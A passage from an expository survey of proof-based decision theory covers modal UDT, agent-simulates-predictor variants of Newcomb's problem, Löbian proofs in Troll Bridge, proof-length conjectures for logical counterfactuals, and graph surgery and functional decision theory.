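If the default is to take both boxes, the agent gets $1,000. If the default is to take only box 2, the agent does so and gets nothing. PA can't prove that the agent takes only box 2, because the agent takes both boxes at worlds 1 and 2.

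Fallenstein and Nate Soares reached the same result by computer after adding modal UDT to Barasz and Herreshoff's program for matches between modal agents. They had earlier derived a different result on a whiteboard. When the program's output contradicted it, they rechecked their proof and found a mistake.

The order in which the agent checks the actions also matters. If it checks action 2 first, its actions are 2, 2, 1, 1 and so on. From world 3 on, the only conditional it can prove is that taking only box 2 yields 0, so it takes only box 2 and gets nothing, whatever its default is.

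Replacing PA with the stronger theory PA+n in the agent or the predictor doesn't help. Some of the early entries in the table repeat, but an agent that checks action 1 first still ends up taking its default action and getting an empty box. The optimality theorem doesn't cover this problem because the payoff depends on whether the action is provable.

### Problems that no modal theory can solve together

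LaVictoire found a simpler pair of problems of this kind. In one, the outcome is good if PA proves that the agent takes action 1, and bad otherwise. The other is the same, but with action 2. An agent that always takes the required action succeeds in either problem alone, but no modal decision theory gets the good outcome in both.

The reason lies in world 0, where every boxed sentence is true. A decision theory mentions outcomes only inside boxes, so it takes the same action at world 0 in both problems. If it takes action 1, PA doesn't prove in the other problem that it takes action 2. If it takes action 2, it fails the problem that requires action 1. So no general optimality theorem can hold for problems that mention the action inside a box. These problems include Troll Bridge, where a troll blows up a bridge if the agent crosses it because of inconsistent reasoning.

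A natural improvement is to use a stronger theory for each new proof search, so that later searches can prove that the earlier ones failed. *PA+100 cannot always predict modal UDT* calls this "escalating" modal UDT and shows that it can still do worse than an agent that always takes the same action. Suppose action 2 yields 5, and action 1 yields 0 if PA+100 proves that the agent takes action 2, and 10 otherwise.

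An agent that always takes action 1 gets 10. At worlds 0 to 100, however, PA+100 proves everything, so action 1 yields 0 there. The escalating agent makes only a few proof searches, all in theories much weaker than PA+100, so it can't rule out these worlds. It finds no proof that action 1 yields 10, but it finds a proof that action 2 yields 5. It takes action 2, and PA+100 proves that it does. The post also gives a problem in which PA+100 doesn't prove which action the agent takes, although the agent uses only weaker theories.

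### When more computing power makes the agent worse off

Gary Drescher described the version of Newcomb's problem in which the agent can simulate a weaker predictor, takes both boxes and finds box 2 empty. This "agent simulates predictor" problem is troubling because a less powerful agent might have got the million.

*Agents that can predict their Newcomb predictor* formally models the problem and a similar case that turns out well. It uses PA and ZFC, the standard axioms of set theory, which prove that PA is sound. In both cases, one program does a limited search for proofs in ZFC, and the other can search through all proofs in PA. The predictor fills box 2 only if it finds a proof that the agent takes just that box. The agent searches for the best payoff first, like modal UDT.

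Suppose the agent uses ZFC with a limit on proof length, and the predictor uses PA without a limit. The agent halts within a known time, so PA can prove what it does by tracing its run. ZFC can prove this, and also that PA never proves anything false about the agent. The agent can therefore prove that the prediction will be correct, and hence that taking only box 2 yields 1,000,000. It can't prove that either action yields 1,001,000, because it would then take that action and the theorem would be false. It therefore takes only box 2, and box 2 is full because PA proves that it does so.

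If the two theories and their limits are exchanged, the agent can search through every proof in PA. It can trace the predictor's run and prove what is in box 2. If the box is full, the agent proves that taking both boxes yields $1,001,000. If it is empty, the agent proves that taking both yields $1,000, and it can't prove that either action yields more. Either way, it takes both boxes. The predictor can prove this in ZFC, so it leaves box 2 empty, and the agent gets $1,000.

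A commenter pointed out that the agent's theory, PA, doesn't prove that the predictor's theory is consistent, so one could argue that the agent is right to take both boxes. The commenter was still worried, because the agent proves that taking only box 2 yields 0 but not that it yields 1,000,000. In the 5-and-10 problem, false counterfactuals of this kind came from spurious proofs, but here the conditional follows from a correct simulation of the predictor, so searching from the best outcome down doesn't remove it.

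*Agent simulates predictor using second level oracles* obtains the same two results for modal UDT without any time limits, so they don't depend on a particular choice of proof lengths. The program that uses ZFC has an ordinary halting oracle. The other has a more powerful oracle, which determines what is provable from PA together with every true sentence of the form "every number n has property P", where P can be checked by calculation. The idea came from Jessica Taylor.

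The agent might do better by thinking less. If it stopped early enough, it could reason that taking only box 2 would leave a short proof for the predictor to find. But it would have to know when to stop early, and nobody in these discussions had a general way to decide this.

Stopping early may also be impossible in practice. Suppose the predictor simulates the agent for N steps and assumes that it takes both boxes if it hasn't finished by then. If N is a large random number, the universe's source code needs about log₂ N bits to specify it. A proof about the universe has to contain that code, so it is at least as long. Trying every text of that length takes more than N steps, so the agent runs out of time before it finds the proof. An agent with a halting oracle avoids this difficulty because it finishes after a few oracle queries.

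### A theory for one player

The optimality theorem covers problems in which the universe runs the agent and the agent reasons about the universe. It doesn't cover problems with another player who reasons about the agent. FairBot, for example, cooperates if PA proves that its opponent cooperates. For the opponent, this is equivalent to Newcomb's problem with a predictor that needs a proof. Cooperating corresponds to taking only box 2, FairBot's cooperation corresponds to box 2 being full, and the four payoffs come in the same order. Modal UDT, checking cooperation first, therefore ends with its default move against FairBot, and FairBot defects. Modal UDT scores 1 if its default is to defect and 0 if its default is to cooperate, while FairBot and PrudentBot both score 2 against FairBot.

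It is also unclear what the best choice is when several outcomes are reasonable. In a game that Slepnev described in 2011, two players each write down a whole number from 0 to 10. If the numbers add up to 10 or less, each player gets their own number in dollars, and otherwise neither gets anything. One player is a human, and the other is a UDT agent that can simulate the human perfectly. The human reasons that the agent will predict whatever number they choose, and writes 9. The agent's best reply is 1, so it gets $1 and the human gets $9, even though the agent is the better predictor.

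*Agent-Simulates-Predictor Variant of the Prisoner's Dilemma* discusses a smaller version, in which the numbers run from 0 to 3. Commenters replied that this is closer to Chicken than to the Prisoner's Dilemma, because the best reply to a greedy opponent is to give way. Some saw no paradox, because the human's choice works like a binding commitment, and in Chicken even a car with a rock on its accelerator would beat a driver who wants to live. The agent could commit itself to 9 too, but if both players did so, both would get nothing. Modal UDT chooses the best reply to a fixed number, but this doesn't settle which player should commit and which should give way.

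Slepnev later said that modal UDT is only for a single player. He expected two such agents to be unpredictable to each other, so neither would find enough conditionals to choose an action. He also thought people should give up hoping that game theory would follow from a decision theory for one player.

Another of his reservations applies even to a single agent. He wrote that the real world looks more like a cellular automaton (a grid of cells that change step by step according to a simple rule) than a modal formula. In a modal formula, the outcome depends on the agent only through its action and what is provable about it, whereas the agent in a cellular automaton is itself a pattern of cells, and the effects of its action spread through the grid one step at a time. One could still ask an oracle for proofs about such a world, but the argument that some PA+n is strong enough works only for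 problems that can be written as modal formulas.

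## When an action counts as evidence that the agent's logic is inconsistent

The chicken rule and modal UDT's method of searching from the best outcome down both protect an agent from the spurious proofs of the 5-and-10 problem. Sam Eisenstat found a problem in which such an agent still rejects the better action. The agent proves that the action would end in disaster, because the agent would take it only if its logic were inconsistent.

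### The troll and the bridge

Abram Demski's *Troll Bridge* presents Eisenstat's result as a story. An agent can cross a bridge or take a worse route through a stream. A troll under the bridge will blow it up if the agent crosses "for a dumb reason", such as faulty logic. In the formal version, the troll acts if PA is inconsistent:

```
def U():
    if A() == "cross":
        return -10 if provable("⊥") else 10
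    return 0
```

PA is consistent, so the troll never acts, and a program that always crosses gets 10. Modal UDT, if it tests crossing before staying for each payoff, stays and gets 0. Let C be the sentence "the agent crosses", and let X be "if the agent crosses, U() = −10". The proof of X goes like this:

1. PA ⊢ C → (□(C → U() = 10) ∨ □(C → U() = 0)). PA easily proves that staying yields 0, so the search stops there at the latest. If the agent crosses, an earlier test about crossing must have succeeded.
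2. PA ⊢ (□X ∧ C) → □¬C. By line 1, there is a proof that crossing yields 10 or 0. A proof of X gives −10 as well, and U() returns only one number, so together they prove that the agent doesn't cross.
3. PA ⊢ □¬C → □C. A proof of ¬C also proves C → U() = 10, which is the first conditional the agent tests. PA can verify that the agent finds this proof and crosses.
4. PA ⊢ (□X ∧ C) → □⊥, from lines 2 and 3.
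5. PA ⊢ □X → X, from line 4, because the troll blows up the bridge if the agent crosses and □⊥ holds.
6. PA ⊢ X, by Löb's theorem.

The agent therefore has a proof that crossing yields −10. If PA is sound, the agent finds no proof that crossing yields anything better, so it acts on the proof that staying yields 0.

Demski's informal version applies Löb's theorem while still assuming that the agent crosses, and a commenter pointed out that this isn't valid in general. "If A, then B" doesn't follow from "if A, then □B → B". For example, if A is the sentence □B → B, the premise is trivial, but the conclusion would be (□B → B) → B, which PA doesn't prove for every B. The six lines above avoid this problem because C is part of X, and line 5 rests on no further assumption.

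Another commenter thought the proof must be a trick, since it assumes something that would make PA inconsistent and then keeps reasoning. The commenter offered a parody in which the same steps supposedly prove "if the agent crosses, 1 = 2". But the parody shows only that if the agent crosses, PA *proves* 1 = 2, whereas Löb's theorem needs 1 = 2 itself to follow. In Troll Bridge, the troll supplies the missing step by making the payoff −10 if the agent crosses and PA is inconsistent (□⊥).

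### A shorter proof from Gödel's theorem

*A Counterexample to an Informal Conjecture on Proof Length and Logical Counterfactuals* gives the result for a simpler agent. Action 1 yields 10 if PA is consistent and 0 if it isn't, and action 2 yields 5. The agent takes action 1 if PA proves that doing so yields 10, and otherwise takes action 2.

Suppose this agent takes action 1. Its search must have succeeded, so PA proves that action 1 yields 10. PA can also verify that the search succeeded, so it proves that the agent takes action 1, and hence that U() = 10. Since U() is 10 only if PA is consistent, PA has proved its own consistency, and by Gödel's second incompleteness theorem it is inconsistent. So if the agent takes action 1, it gets 0.

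PA can carry out this whole argument, so it proves that action 1 yields 0, and the agent takes action 2. A commenter on *pitfalls with proofs*, a 2022 retelling of the bridge story, suspected that the problem was closely tied to Gödel's second theorem, and this argument makes the connection explicit.

### Fallenstein's version

Fallenstein had already found a similar failure while studying the side effects of playing chicken. In this variant of the 5-and-10 problem, there are two actions and three outcomes. Action 2 always leads to the middle outcome. Action 1 leads to the best outcome, unless it is provable that the agent doesn't take action 1, in which case it leads to the worst. If a₁ and a₂ stand for the two actions, the problem consists of these formulas:

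- best: a₁ ∧ ¬□¬a₁
- middle: a₂
- worst: a₁ ∧ □¬a₁

An agent that takes action 1 can't be one that provably doesn't take it, if PA is sound. Taking action 1 therefore always leads to the best outcome in fact. Modal UDT takes action 2 all the same, because PA proves a₁ → □¬a₁, "if I take action 1, it is provable that I don't":

1. PA ⊢ □(a₁ → □¬a₁) → □(a₁ → worst), by the definition of the worst outcome.
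2. PA ⊢ a₁ → (□(a₁ → best) ∨ □(a₁ → middle)). The search stops at the latest when it finds that action 2 leads to the middle outcome.
3. PA ⊢ □(a₁ → □¬a₁) → (a₁ → □¬a₁). By lines 1 and 2, action 1 provably leads to two different outcomes, so the agent provably doesn't take it.
4. PA ⊢ a₁ → □¬a₁, by Löb's theorem.

So PA proves that action 1 leads to the worst outcome. If the agent took action 1 anyway, line 4 would mean that PA proved something false.

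### Only one world to judge by

The chain of worlds shows where these conclusions come from. The first table is for Troll Bridge, with one agent that searches for proofs in PA and another that uses PA+1:

| World | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| □⊥ | true | false | false | false |
| Agent using PA | crosses | stays | stays | stays |
| Its payoff | −10 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Agent using PA+1 | crosses | crosses | crosses | crosses |
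| Its payoff | −10 | 10 | 10 | 10 |

At world 0 everything is provable, so the PA agent acts on its first test and crosses. The bridge blows up, because PA is inconsistent there. At world 1, "if I cross, I get 10" is no longer provable, since it was false at world 0. But "if I stay, I get 10" is provable, since it was true at world 0, where the agent didn't stay, so the agent now stays. From world 2 on, neither action provably yields 10, and staying provably yields 0 but crossing doesn't.

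The agent that uses PA+1 ignores world 0 when it looks for proofs. At world 1 it has no other world to check, so everything is still provable and it crosses. PA is consistent at world 1, so it gets 10. At every later world, crossing has yielded 10 at every earlier world except world 0, so the agent crosses again.

Fallenstein's problem follows the same pattern:

| World | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
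| □¬a₁ | true | false | false | false |
| Agent using PA | 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Its outcome | worst | middle | middle | middle |
| Agent using PA+1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Its outcome | worst | best | best | best |

The row for □¬a₁ is the same for both agents because both take action 1 at world 0. It also matches the row for □⊥, so the two problems are equivalent for these agents.

A conditional about an action is provable if it holds at every world where the agent takes the action. The PA agent takes the risky action only at world 0, so a conditional about that action is provable if it holds there. At world 0, PA "proves" that the agent won't take the action, and the agent takes it only for that reason. The chicken rule had the same side effect in Newcomb's problem, where it was harmless. Here it matters because the payoff depends on whether PA "proves" a contradiction, which it does at world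 0.

### How far a stronger theory helps

Giving the agent PA+1, the remedy both tables suggest, fails if the problem is strengthened to match. Suppose the troll blows up the bridge if PA+1 is inconsistent, which is the case at worlds 0 and 1. The PA+1 agent crosses at both worlds and gets −10. At world 2 it finds that crossing yielded −10 at world 1, the only world it consults, so it does not cross there or at any later world. In general, an agent that uses PA+n fails if the troll checks the consistency of PA+n. Fallenstein's problem returns in the same way if its □ refers to proofs in PA+1.

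Any theory stronger than the one the troll checks solves the new version of Troll Bridge. Some versions of the story refer to what is provable about the agent's action, but the only boxed sentence in this one is □⊥, which doesn't mention the agent. The problem is therefore provably extensional, so the optimality theorem for modal UDT applies.

Fallenstein suspected that the other problem was not provably extensional, and the chain confirms this. One agent always takes action 1, and another takes action 1 only if PA is consistent. At world 1 both take action 1, but the first gets the best outcome and the second gets the worst, because it took action 2 at world 0. So GL can't prove that agents who take the same action get the same outcome, even though in reality they do.

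The difference matters if the agent tests its actions in the other order. Here is Fallenstein's original problem for an agent that uses PA+1 and tests action 2 first:

| World | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| □¬a₁ | true | true | true | false |
| Action | 2 | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| Outcome | middle | middle | worst | middle |

The agent first takes action 1 at world 2. It has not taken action 1 at any earlier world, so □¬a₁ is still true and the outcome is the worst one. A stronger theory only postpones this. With PA+n, the agent first takes action 1 at world n+1, gets the worst outcome, and takes action 2 at every later world. No consistency axiom is strong enough for this agent, and the optimality theorem does not guarantee that one exists.

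In Troll Bridge, changing the order has the opposite effect. An agent that uses PA and tests staying first stays at world 0. At world 1, "if I cross, I get 10" is provable because the agent didn't cross at world 0. The agent therefore crosses, and it gets 10 because PA is consistent at world 1. The same happens at every later world. Line 3 of the Löbian proof fails for this agent, because a proof that it doesn't cross no longer guarantees that it crosses. As with Benson-Tilsen's agents, whether the agent takes the better action depends on a seemingly arbitrary detail of the search.

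A commenter on *Troll Bridge* raised a similar objection about the agent's default action, and found it suspicious that the argument was so sensitive to the code. Demski replied that it would be worrying in itself if an agent reasoned sensibly only with the right default, since a programmer has no general way to know which default that is. Demski also replied that we can adapt the troll to the agent, because the troll is supposed to punish crossing for a dumb reason, and that reason may differ between programs. The second reply works for the search order too. The agent that tests staying first crosses at world 1 only because of a vacuous conditional. If the troll checks the consistency of PA+1, the agent gets −10 at that world and stays from world 2 on.

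### A test that the agent passes

An outside observer might want to detect when an agent has misjudged its options. *Third-person counterfactuals* distinguishes asking "what if I did this?" while deciding from asking whether another agent should have acted differently. The optimality theorem helps with the second question only indirectly, because it compares the agent with *different* agents, and we usually want to know whether the same agent would have done better with another action.

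The post proposes that an action *leads to* an outcome if PA proves that the action implies the outcome and doesn't prove that the agent avoids the action. The second condition excludes spurious conditionals. A situation is *fully informative* if every action leads to some outcome. In such situations, modal UDT always takes an action that leads to the best available outcome.

The definition can also return no answer, which is an advantage because it is a sign not to expect good results. Suppose that action 1 is rewarded if PA is consistent and action 2 is rewarded otherwise. Modal UDT using PA does badly on this problem, and the definition returns no answer because PA proves no single outcome for action 1.

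Fallenstein's problem lacks this warning sign. PA proves that action 2 leads to the middle outcome and that action 1 leads to the worst, and it doesn't prove that the agent avoids either action. The situation is therefore fully informative, and by this standard the agent has chosen optimally. Fallenstein considered this the real reason to care about the example. Every modal decision theory already fails its own "evil" problem, but in that problem the agent would plausibly have been punished whatever it did. In Fallenstein's problem, the same agent would have done better by taking the other action, but both its own reasoning and the outside test imply that it wouldn't have.

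### Bad news or a bad effect

Demski objects to the agent's certainty that the bridge *would* blow up. An agent that doesn't know whether its logic is consistent should also be uncertain what would happen if it crossed. Demski doesn't object to the decision to stay, which is reasonable for an agent that acts only on proofs. Such an agent can't prove that PA is consistent, so it can't prove that the bridge is safe.

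Eisenstat considered defending the agent on the grounds that a counterfactual may depend on what the reasoner knows, and that we may expect the bridge to hold only because we know that PA is consistent. But a lack of that knowledge would explain why PA could not prove what happens if the agent crosses. PA instead proves that the bridge would not hold, which appears to be wrong.

*A Counterexample to an Informal Conjecture on Proof Length and Logical Counterfactuals* locates the mistake in the proof's step from "the agent takes action 1" to "its search for a proof succeeded". This step is valid, but it infers a cause from its effect, since the search determines the action. In a causal diagram, cutting the links between an action and its causes rules out such inferences, but nobody has an equally clear way to cut links between mathematical facts.

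Demski compares the agent to one that follows evidential decision theory, which judges an action by how good the news of having taken it would be. The standard objection is the Smoking Lesion problem. In this hypothetical, smoking is harmless, but a lesion makes people more likely both to smoke and to get cancer. A person who wants to smoke should do so, because abstaining doesn't remove the lesion, yet the theory seems to advise against it. In Troll Bridge, an inconsistency in PA corresponds to the lesion, because it would make both the agent cross and the bridge blow up. The proof-based agent adds "I cross" to what it knows and derives what follows, as if it had observed itself crossing.

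An observer who knows the source code and sees the agent step onto the bridge should conclude that PA is inconsistent and move away. A commenter on *Troll Bridge* argued, and Demski agreed, that the agent's conditional, "if the agent crosses, the bridge blows up", is therefore correct for an observer but wrong for the agent, which should consider only what crossing would cause.

Philosophers have defended similar views of choice without discussing proof-searching programs. In *Decision, Causality, and Pre-Determination*, Kment proposes judging an option by the possible worlds where one takes it and every fact that one's decision doesn't causally affect stays the same. If the consistency of PA counts as such a fact, crossing is worth 10. But the agent's decision doesn't causally affect its source code either, and the source code and arithmetic together determine that the agent stays. So no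 possible world keeps all of this fixed and has the agent cross.

*Law-Abiding Causal Decision Theory* handles the corresponding problem about laws of nature by allowing impossible worlds, in which the laws determine that a person does one thing but the person does another. Doing otherwise then makes no difference to the laws. The analogous world for the bridge would have the same program, a consistent PA, and an agent that crosses anyway. This gives the answer most people want, but a programmer would still need a rule for what else is true in such a world, because in ordinary logic everything follows from a contradiction.

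### In the agent's defence

The simplest defence of staying off the bridge came from a commenter, who made it sound sensible by restating the proof in plain words. If I cross, I must have proved that crossing is a good idea, which means I have proved my own consistency, and only an inconsistent reasoner can do that.

The same commenter warned against banning every inference from an action to the proof behind it. Suppose a bridge is safe exactly if there is a proof that it is safe. The ban would exclude the argument "If I cross, I must have proved it safe, so it is safe", which seems fair. Demski replied that the agent doesn't need this argument. "The bridge is safe" is equivalent to its own provability, like Henkin's sentence, so Löb's theorem proves it without mentioning what the agent does.

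The most common complaint about the agent is that it seems to believe it controls whether PA is consistent. One commenter in the discussion defended the agent by arguing that everything controls whether PA is consistent. If a ball stopped rolling and also kept rolling, a contradiction would be true and PA would be inconsistent. If the agent crosses when its source code implies that it won't, that is the same kind of contradiction. The commenter suggested that people who find this absurd don't take seriously the possibility that their logic is inconsistent.

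Demski thought that this confused two claims. PA proves that the ball doesn't both stop and keep rolling, so an agent that uses PA rules this out completely. The agent can't rule out that PA also proves a contradiction, but that is a claim about proofs, not about the ball. But Demski had no direct argument against the idea of controlling PA's consistency. The remaining objections were that the agent's only reason to expect the bridge to collapse is that it expects this, and that agents who reason this way do worse.

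Saying the agent controls whether PA is consistent also reverses the direction of influence, because PA's consistency affects what the agent does. Similarly, if a man would jump off a roof only if he had gone mad, his jumping would be evidence of madness but wouldn't cause it.

### The chess player's mistake

To show what is wrong with the reasoning, Demski imagined a chess player who can force checkmate in four moves by putting their queen in danger. The player thinks that only weak players endanger their queen, and that a weak player would bungle the next three moves. The player therefore expects to bungle them after making this move, and doesn't make it. The player's mistake is to judge the move foolish before working out where it leads.

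The commenter who had restated the proof objected that a player whose skill varies from day to day, and who has just made several poor moves, has good reason to avoid a plan that requires precision. Demski agreed, and also accepted that a foolish-looking move can be evidence that more mistakes will follow. The inference is circular only if the expected mistakes are the sole reason the move looks foolish.

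It is hard to say whether Troll Bridge is circular in this way. The troll's threat alone gives no reason to think that crossing is foolish. But an agent that acts only on proofs has an independent reason to distrust itself if it crosses. It knows that it can't prove its own consistency, so it knows that it would cross only if something had gone wrong. Demski could imagine deciding that this agent is more like the cautious player than the confused one. That defence isn't available to an agent that weighs probabilities and can accept a small risk, so Demski regards the probabilistic version of the problem as more serious.

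### Is the problem too hard?

Demski was more willing to say that Troll Bridge is too strict a test for a theory of counterfactuals than to say that the agent's counterfactual is reasonable. The scenario is unlikely to arise in practice, but Demski uses it to test theories rather than to predict how real agents will fail.

Still, the problem is hard to dismiss as unfair, because the troll rewards every agent that crosses, however it decided, and even a program that does no reasoning collects the 10. Dropping the chicken rule is not a simple fix either. Without the rule, or a search order that has the same effect, the agent is again vulnerable to the spurious proofs of the 5-and-10 problem, which Demski considers much more common than trolls.

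## Replacing the material conditional

The chicken rule and modal UDT keep the material conditional, and they protect only the agent that does the reasoning from the conditional's worst effects. In *Two Attempts to Formalize Counterpossible Reasoning in Deterministic Settings*, Soares and Fallenstein apply modal UDT's search to a different program, which always returns Low. The actions High, Med and Low lead to payoffs of 3, 2 and 1. PA proves that the program doesn't return Med, so it also proves "if the program returns Med, the payoff is 3". If the search tests Med before High, it picks Med as the program's best action.

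Several researchers have tried to keep the logic and find a better "if". It would have to work for *counterpossibles*, which are counterfactuals with an impossible first part. A program without input returns the same thing on every run, so supposing that it returns something else contradicts arithmetic. Some counterpossibles still seem to make sense. Soares and Fallenstein give the example of P = NP, the claim that computers can quickly solve every problem whose solutions they can quickly check. They note that we can imagine how the internet's cryptography would fail if P = NP were true, and that this account would still seem right after a proof that P = NP is false.

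### Comparing the lengths of proofs

At a MIRI workshop in May 2015, Scott Garrabrant proposed using the length of proofs to recognise good conditionals:

*If the shortest proof of φ → ψ is much shorter than the shortest proof of φ → ¬ψ, then ψ really would be true if φ were.*

In the 5-and-10 problem, "if I take the $10, I get $10" follows in a few lines from the source code of U(). The opposite conditional, "if I take the $10, I don't get $10", needs a proof that the agent doesn't take the $10, which is usually much longer. If that proof happens to be short, both conditionals follow from it in a few more lines. Neither conditional then has a much shorter proof than the other, so the conjecture selects neither, which avoids a wrong answer.

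Most people at the workshop thought the conjecture had to be false, but they had trouble finding a counterexample and began to call it the "Trolljecture". Garrabrant left it informal on purpose, with no definition of "much shorter" and no choice of proof system. The length of the shortest proof depends on the system, and a stronger theory may prove in a few lines something that PA can't prove at all. Garrabrant didn't want to count a case as a counterexample if our reason for rejecting the conditional was a short proof in such a theory. This makes the conjecture harder to refute but also harder to use, because an agent has to search for proofs in some particular system.

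*A Counterexample to an Informal Conjecture on Proof Length and Logical Counterfactuals* describes Eisenstat's refutation of the conjecture, which uses a simpler relative of Troll Bridge. Action 1 yields 10 if PA is consistent and 0 if it isn't, and the agent takes action 1 only if PA proves that doing so yields 10. PA proves A() = 1 → U() = 0. It doesn't prove A() = 1 → U() ≠ 0, because at world 0 the agent takes action 1 and gets 0. The conjecture therefore implies that if the agent took action 1, it would get 0 and PA would be inconsistent. But PA is consistent, so action 1 should yield 10.

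Eisenstat gave a second version to answer the objection that the rival conditional has no proof in the first, so there is no second proof length to compare. In this version, the agent searches only proofs of up to n characters. PA can then trace the agent's run and prove that it doesn't take action 1, so every conditional about action 1 has a proof. The proof that action 1 yields 0 has a length proportional to log n. Any proof that action 1 yields 10 must be longer than n characters, since the agent would otherwise have found it and taken action 1.

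The short proof runs backwards, from the action to the successful search that must have caused it, but its length doesn't show this. In a discussion reproduced beneath *A new proposal for logical counterfactuals*, Eisenstat described the conjecture as the claim that the conditionals that proof-based UDT uses are genuine counterfactuals, but the counterexample shows that some of them are not.

### Reasoning from inconsistent premises

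LaVictoire revived the idea in *Proof Length and Logical Counterfactuals Revisited*, after talking to Jonathan Lee and Holger Dell. The new version adds the supposition to the axioms, together with whatever else should stay fixed, even if the result is inconsistent. Inconsistent axioms prove every statement, but some statements have much shorter proofs than others. The value of a statement is the length of the shortest proof of its negation, divided by the combined length of the shortest proofs of the statement and its negation. If the shortest proof of the statement is 100 characters long and the shortest proof of its negation is 900, the value is 0.9.

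In Eisenstat's example, the axioms are those of PA, plus "PA is consistent" and A() = 1. U() = 10 then follows almost immediately from the source code of U(). A proof that U() is not 10 apparently has to go through Gödel's second incompleteness theorem first, so U() = 10 has a value close to 1. This is the intuitive answer, but it depends on someone's decision to keep the consistency of PA fixed.

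Eisenstat found a counterexample to this version too, and later said there was "nothing deep" about it, because it is easy to write statements that are difficult to evaluate. Proof length measures how hard a fact is to prove, which may have little to do with what the fact depends on.

The method is also of little use when the supposition is plainly false. If 5263 were equal to 3126, then 5262 would presumably be equal to 3125, and nothing would follow about how many colours a map needs. But PA derives a contradiction from 5263 = 3126 in a few steps, and every other statement follows from that, so no statement gets a value very close to 0 or 1. LaVictoire thought this might be an advantage. A mathematician can say a fair amount about what would follow if a theorem with a very long proof were false, but much less about a world where simple arithmetic fails.

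*Counterfactual Induction* tries to build values of this kind into an algorithm that learns to estimate mathematical statements. A statement gets a low value in an impossible world if it leads to a contradiction much sooner than the world's own axioms do. These values can't always be probabilities. Suppose exactly one of four events happens, and every statement naming one, two or three of the events as candidates has a value of about ½. The basic rules for values seem to allow this. The values of the four statements that name three events then add up to about 2, but their probabilities would add up to 3, because each event appears in three of the statements.

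*A new proposal for logical counterfactuals* treats proof length as a kind of time. An agent observes a theorem at time k if its proof has length k, and a theorem can influence only later ones. Daniel Satanove objected that this assumes an agent that goes through all proofs in order of length. Delaying every proof of a sum such as a + b = c by one step would probably work just as well. If so, the order describes how a particular agent learns mathematics, and two agents with different methods could disagree about what would have happened.

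### Surgery on a graph

Another approach is to specify directly what depends on what. Causal decision theory does this with a graph of causes and effects. One cuts the action off from its causes and sets its value directly. Soares and Fallenstein consider doing the same with a graph that also shows *logical* dependence. The agent's algorithm A() has its own node, with arrows to everything that runs it, and one sets the value of that node instead.

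The difference matters when an agent plays the Prisoner's Dilemma against an exact copy of itself. In the causal graph, the two actions are separate. If the opponent cooperates with probability p, cooperating yields 2p on average and defecting yields 2p + 1, so defecting looks better for every p. In the logical graph, both actions depend on A(). Setting A() to C yields 2 and setting it to D yields 1, so the agent cooperates.

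Surgery would also fix the proof-based agent's mistakes. In the 5-and-10 problem, setting A() to 10 makes U() return 10, whatever the agent actually does. In Troll Bridge, the graph would have no arrow from the agent's action to the consistency of PA, so the bridge would hold. In *My Current Take on Counterfactuals*, Demski calls this an "easy" way to pass Troll Bridge. It is available to any decision theory that already has a notion of causal or logical counterfactuals, but the theory still needs a source for that notion.

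Soares and Fallenstein describe two obstacles. One is that drawing the graph requires identifying everything in the world that runs the agent's algorithm. An opponent might run the same algorithm in another programming language or in deliberately obscure code, and no general procedure can decide whether two programs always give the same output.

Finding perfect copies isn't enough either. Suppose the opponent does what the agent does 80% of the time and the opposite otherwise. The graph then needs arrows to the opponent from both A() and a source of randomness. With the usual payoffs, cooperating yields 1.6 on average and defecting yields 1.4, so an agent that overlooked the arrow from A() would wrongly defect. Partial predictors like this one may be common. Soares and Fallenstein give the example of an AI system whose programmers know its workings well enough to predict it with 90% accuracy.

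The other obstacle is working out what changes when one sets A() by hand. A program that calls A() changes, but another program might never mention A() and base its decisions on a rough model of the agent, and it is unclear whether that model would change too. Changing one mathematical fact while keeping all the others gives a contradiction, so either other facts must change or some law of logic must be dropped, and there is no rule for choosing which. Soares and Fallenstein were not sure that a satisfactory general method exists. They also pointed out that anyone who had one wouldn't need the graph, because the universe program already describes how the payoff depends on A().

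### Which fact depends on which?

The arrows in a causal graph follow the order of events in time, but mathematical facts don't occur at particular times. Eisenstat thought it absurd that there should be a fact about whether 417 × 596 = 248532 comes before or after 251 × 622 = 156122.

One could instead order facts by what the agent knows, so that it holds fixed what it has established and lets the rest vary. This fails in Newcomb's problem with transparent boxes, where the agent can see whether box 2 is full but still has to consider how the contents would differ if it were an agent that chose differently.

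Eisenstat knew of only one proposal that both defines a network of mathematical facts and works on some easy examples. It puts the agent's decision first, orders everything else arbitrarily, and then counts everything that provably follows from the decision as its effect. This works wherever proof-based UDT works. It fails on Eisenstat's counterexample, as proof-based UDT does, because the inconsistency of PA provably follows from taking action 1.

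*Provability counterfactuals vs three* (2015) approached the question from the other side, by testing how closely provable conditionals resemble surgery. David Galles and Judea Pearl had proposed three axioms for causal counterfactuals in 1998:

- **Composition.** If setting x would make w true, then setting w as well makes no difference to whether y is true.
- **Effectiveness.** Setting x makes x true.
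- **Reversibility.** If setting x and w would make y true, and setting x and y would make w true, then setting x alone would make y true.

If we replace "setting x would make y true" with □(x → y), the first two axioms follow from GL, but the third can fail. Let y be the statement that one copy of a program returns 1, and w the statement that a second copy does. Suppose the program in fact returns 2, and x is an unrelated truth. PA proves that each copy returns 1 if the other does, so the premises of the third axiom hold. But x does not imply that either copy returns 1, so the conclusion fails. When the premises hold, the conclusion holds only if PA proves that x implies at least one of y and w.

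A commenter suggested that this is as it should be, because facts that depend on each other can settle in more than one way. The post's author agreed that losing the third axiom is less serious than losing either of the others. Eisenstat's counterexample is more worrying because it satisfies the first two axioms and still gives the wrong answer, so passing a test of this kind doesn't ensure that the arrows point the right way.

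Functional decision theory is the best-known published form of the surgery idea. Levinstein and Soares (2020) present it in *Cheating Death in Damascus* as an alternative to both causal and evidential decision theory. An agent following the theory asks which *output of its decision function* would lead to the best outcome. The theory relies on subjunctive dependence, a relation that is supposed to connect different implementations of the same function. Kocurek (2024) points out in *Counterpossibles, Functional Decision Theory, and Artificial Agents* that this requires a theory of counterpossibles, and that proponents of functional decision theory admit they lack a satisfactory one.

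### Replacing the program

*A possible resolution to spurious counterfactuals* replaces the agent with a program that makes the choice in question and behaves like the original agent in every other situation. This is a kind of surgery that needs no graph, and it lets the agent evaluate one decision at a time in a game with several. In the post's example, a player makes two choices and wins a prize only if they match.

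The method changes only the places where the universe visibly uses the agent, so a commenter equated it with causal decision theory. The post's author replied that the aim was only to make very simple decisions work, and accepted that the method can't distinguish reliably choosing something from having committed to it in advance.

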